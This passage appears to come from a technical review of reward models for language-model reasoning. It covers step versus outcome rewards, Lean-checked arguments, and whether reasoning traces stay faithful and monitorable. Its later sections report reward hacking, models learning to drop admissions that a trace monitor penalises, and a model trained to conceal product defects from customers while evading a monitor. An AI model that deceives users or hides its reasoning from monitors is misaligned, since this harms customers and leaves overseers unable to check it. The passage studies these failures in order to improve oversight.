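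To get more from each label, the team mostly had labellers check solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the reward model missed. In a smaller simulation, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. The answer key was therefore still useful for choosing which solutions to label.

Lightman and colleagues used the step labels to train a reward model that scores steps, then had it choose the best of 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams. Its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison where both models were trained on the same solutions.

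In the experiment, the team used the reward model only to pick among finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them. DeepSeek did try step scoring in reinforcement learning but gave it up. Guo and colleagues report that it is hard to define one step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether the step is correct. Models label steps unreliably, and people can't label enough of them. Guo and colleagues also considered reward hacking inevitable once a learned model scores the steps.

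Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In DeepSeek's example, scores from its helpfulness reward model kept rising during training while results on programming-contest problems fell. Step scorers can be hacked too, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using them as the main reward because a model can learn to exploit their systematic errors.

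Final-answer checks can also fail, as when a wrong program passes its unit tests. But DeepSeek found them robust when the answer is short and well defined. A developer who replaces these checks with a learned judge of reasoning may therefore get a reward that checks more but is easier to cheat.

### Checking steps by program

*LeanPRM* (2026), which uses the proof language Lean to supervise the checking of proofs in ordinary language, describes the shift from human to automatic labeling of steps. One automatic method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue a solution many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. Because this method checks only against a reference answer, it can miss faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer. After "60 − 50 = 10", most continuations would probably end in 10 dollars, so the subtraction would get a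 high score.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with fixed rules. Each operation has specified input and output types, and a program checks that every step complies with them. A similar check on units would reject the subtraction in the Weng attempt, because subtracting minutes from minutes can't give dollars, but it would pass 0.20 × 50 = 100, which has the right units and the wrong value.

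Lean can go further and check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, used it to reward parts of a response separately. Each of their questions gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or impossible to settle. The model argues for each of the three possibilities in turn, with a Lean proof for "true" and another for "false", and then chooses. A token inside argument *r* gets this advantage:

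$$A_t = A_{\text{response}} + \lambda A_r$$

The first term depends on the final answer and the format, and is the same for the whole response. The second differs from argument to argument. It rewards a correct verdict, a proof that Lean accepts and consistency with the final choice, and *λ* sets its weight. A good argument can therefore earn credit in a response that ends in the wrong choice. Qwen3-8B averaged these scores over six sets of questions:

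| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, original questions | 80.7% |
| Untrained, with the questions also translated into Lean | 90.0% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 92.7% |
| GRPO with separate rewards for the arguments as well | 93.7% |
| The same, with up to three attempts to repair a failed proof | 96.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the translation and the repairs, not from rewards. Rewarding the arguments separately added about one point. The outcome reward beat random rewards by less than a point, so this model had little left to learn from either kind of reward.

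Misplacing the rewards did far more damage. When Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments, accuracy fell to 72.8%. When they spread each argument's reward over the whole response, accuracy was 90.8%, lower than with no step rewards. These figures all measure the share of right answers, so they don't show how many right answers still rest on a bad argument.

### Reasoning that people can't read

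When a reward checks only the result and the format, a model's written reasoning can mix languages, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces did. Guo and colleagues think the mixing may reflect pretraining data that was mostly Chinese and English. A word in either language earns the same reward if it leads to the right answer.

They tested a remedy on a smaller model that also mixed languages. Under ordinary reward training, the mixing in its traces steadily increased. An extra reward for keeping to one language stopped this increase. It made the traces more readable and left mathematics scores about the same, but programming scores dropped slightly.

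DeepSeek also edited the cold-start traces for DeepSeek-R1 in ways beyond the rewriting by annotators and a language model described earlier. It had DeepSeek-V3 translate each trace into the language of its question. R1-Zero's closing summaries gave only the final answer, so DeepSeek-V3 wrote short solutions to go with them. DeepSeek estimates that creating all of DeepSeek-R1's SFT data used about $10,000 of processor time, compared with $202,000 for training R1-Zero. These figures exclude the annotators' pay.

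The edited traces use "I" more often, while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek made this change mainly because users found such traces more engaging. It concedes that they may inspire unwarranted trust, and says that the lively style comes from its own engineering, not from humanlike intelligence in the model. Editing made the traces easier to read, but not necessarily a better record of how the model reached its answers.

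### Does scoring the trace make it more honest?

A person or a second model can check a reasoning trace for signs of a shortcut or a harmful plan that the final answer wouldn't reveal. This kind of oversight works only if the trace reflects what the model is doing. Researchers disagree about whether training should reward the trace to keep it accurate.

Uesato and colleagues argue for scoring each reasoning step. People can approve a step only if they understand it, so their approval favours understandable reasoning, while rewards for results may favour strategies that nobody can follow. Judging each action as it happens also reduces a model's incentive to tamper with its own evaluation. For example, an assistant might get better overall ratings later by gradually changing its users' tastes, but it would gain nothing from this if each action's reward was fixed at the time. Lightman and colleagues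 make a similar safety argument and report that scoring each step also performed better in their experiments.

Evidence that outcome rewards neglect the trace comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and tracked two properties of its traces. One is causal importance, or how much the answer depends on the trace. To measure it, they cut the trace off after *k* of its *T* tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability *p*ₖ of the answer that it had given after the full trace:

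$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model ends its trace on the Weng problem with a 95% probability of answering 10. If the probability was already 95% before the model wrote anything and stayed there, the score is 0 and the trace made no difference. If it was 5% for the first half of the trace and 95% after the conversion, the score is about 0.25.

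The other property is sufficiency. A second model gets the trace with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if the model gives the same answer both times. "0.20 dollars a minute for 50 minutes" would pass, and "convert the units, then multiply" would fail. The invalid subtraction would probably pass too, because the test checks only whether a trace is explicit, not whether it is correct.

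Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and sufficiency fell on 17. On puzzles that involved manipulating a grid of numbers, for example, the model got more answers right while its traces shrank to vague plans, probably because the model didn't need the traces. On puzzles where both scores ended up very low, a copy trained to answer directly did about 5 points better than the one that wrote traces. On the other puzzles, the copy that wrote traces did 18 points better. The finding is therefore less worrying for tasks too hard for a model to solve without written steps than for tasks it can answer directly.

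One reason to leave the written reasoning out of the reward is that penalising what the model writes can teach it to hide what it does. Suppose a monitor penalises traces in which the model admits to guessing. The model can avoid the penalty by guessing less or by no longer admitting it, and the reward is the same for both. Dropping the admission may well be easier, and if the model does that, the monitor loses the evidence it relied on.

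Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, cite four studies from 2025 as evidence that training against a monitor can make traces less informative. Their own experiments test whether traces stay informative when nobody scores them. They trained two small models with rewards for accuracy and format only. They then put hints in the questions and had another model judge from each trace whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is the judge's accuracy on affected answers multiplied by its accuracy on unaffected ones. Guessing would give 0.25 and perfect judgement 1.

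| Training questions | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Traces usually became more informative early in training, then levelled off or declined. The middle column somewhat overstates the gain because it shows the best result from the first 300 steps, which includes chance fluctuations. In one model, training on science made traces about programming questions much less informative.

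These results contradict those of Yu and colleagues less than they seem to. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the trace. A model can mention a hint more reliably and still not need its written steps to reach an answer. Xiong and colleagues also started with two models that had already learned to write long traces, whereas Qwen2.5-3B had not. In the puzzle experiments, traces that started out explicit tended to stay explicit, which suggests that an outcome reward mostly preserves a model's existing writing habits.

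Traces can still become harder to read when no reward scores them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B that learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers. The documents also described a threat of shutdown and a monitor that reads traces. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward acted on the traces, but the traces came to show the model's strategy less clearly. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of cases where there was one, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. Further training aimed at the traces reversed much of this, which is evidence that some kinds of training pressure on traces can make them easier to monitor.

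*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes a reward for the trace that ignores how good the reasoning looks. One judge sees only the final answer and decides whether it went the way a hint pointed. Another sees only the trace and decides whether it openly gives the hint as a reason. The model loses reward if only one of these is true. As long as the judges can't be fooled, the model gains nothing by hiding the hint's influence.

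Yu and colleagues added causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so they also applied a stricter test that removed such copies, and the improvement remained. Rewards like these seem more promising than rewards for reasoning that merely looks good, but the evidence so far comes from small experiments.

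### Imitated reasoning

SFT traces look sound because training makes the model reproduce text that looked sound. Raters in the GSM8K experiment found a lower rate of wrong steps after SFT, but they could judge only the written text. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent the model's reasoning, most of which may happen inside the network. The models described earlier that learned from mismatched traces are an extreme case, because they answered most problems correctly without ever writing a valid trace.

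Training a model to imitate written reasoning can still lead it to rely on its own reasoning. Yu and colleagues gave the model a little SFT before the reward training on eight puzzles where both of their scores had ended near zero. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the traces, and the SFT loss left out the final answers, so the model learned how to work through the puzzles without being trained on their answers.

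| Traces used in SFT | Causal importance after reward training | Sufficiency after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without any traces and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Sixty-four written examples were therefore enough to change how the model used its reasoning, at least on these puzzles. Reading the traces could not have established this; it had to be tested by cutting them short and checking whether the answers changed. A developer can run the same test on any model whose token probabilities are available.
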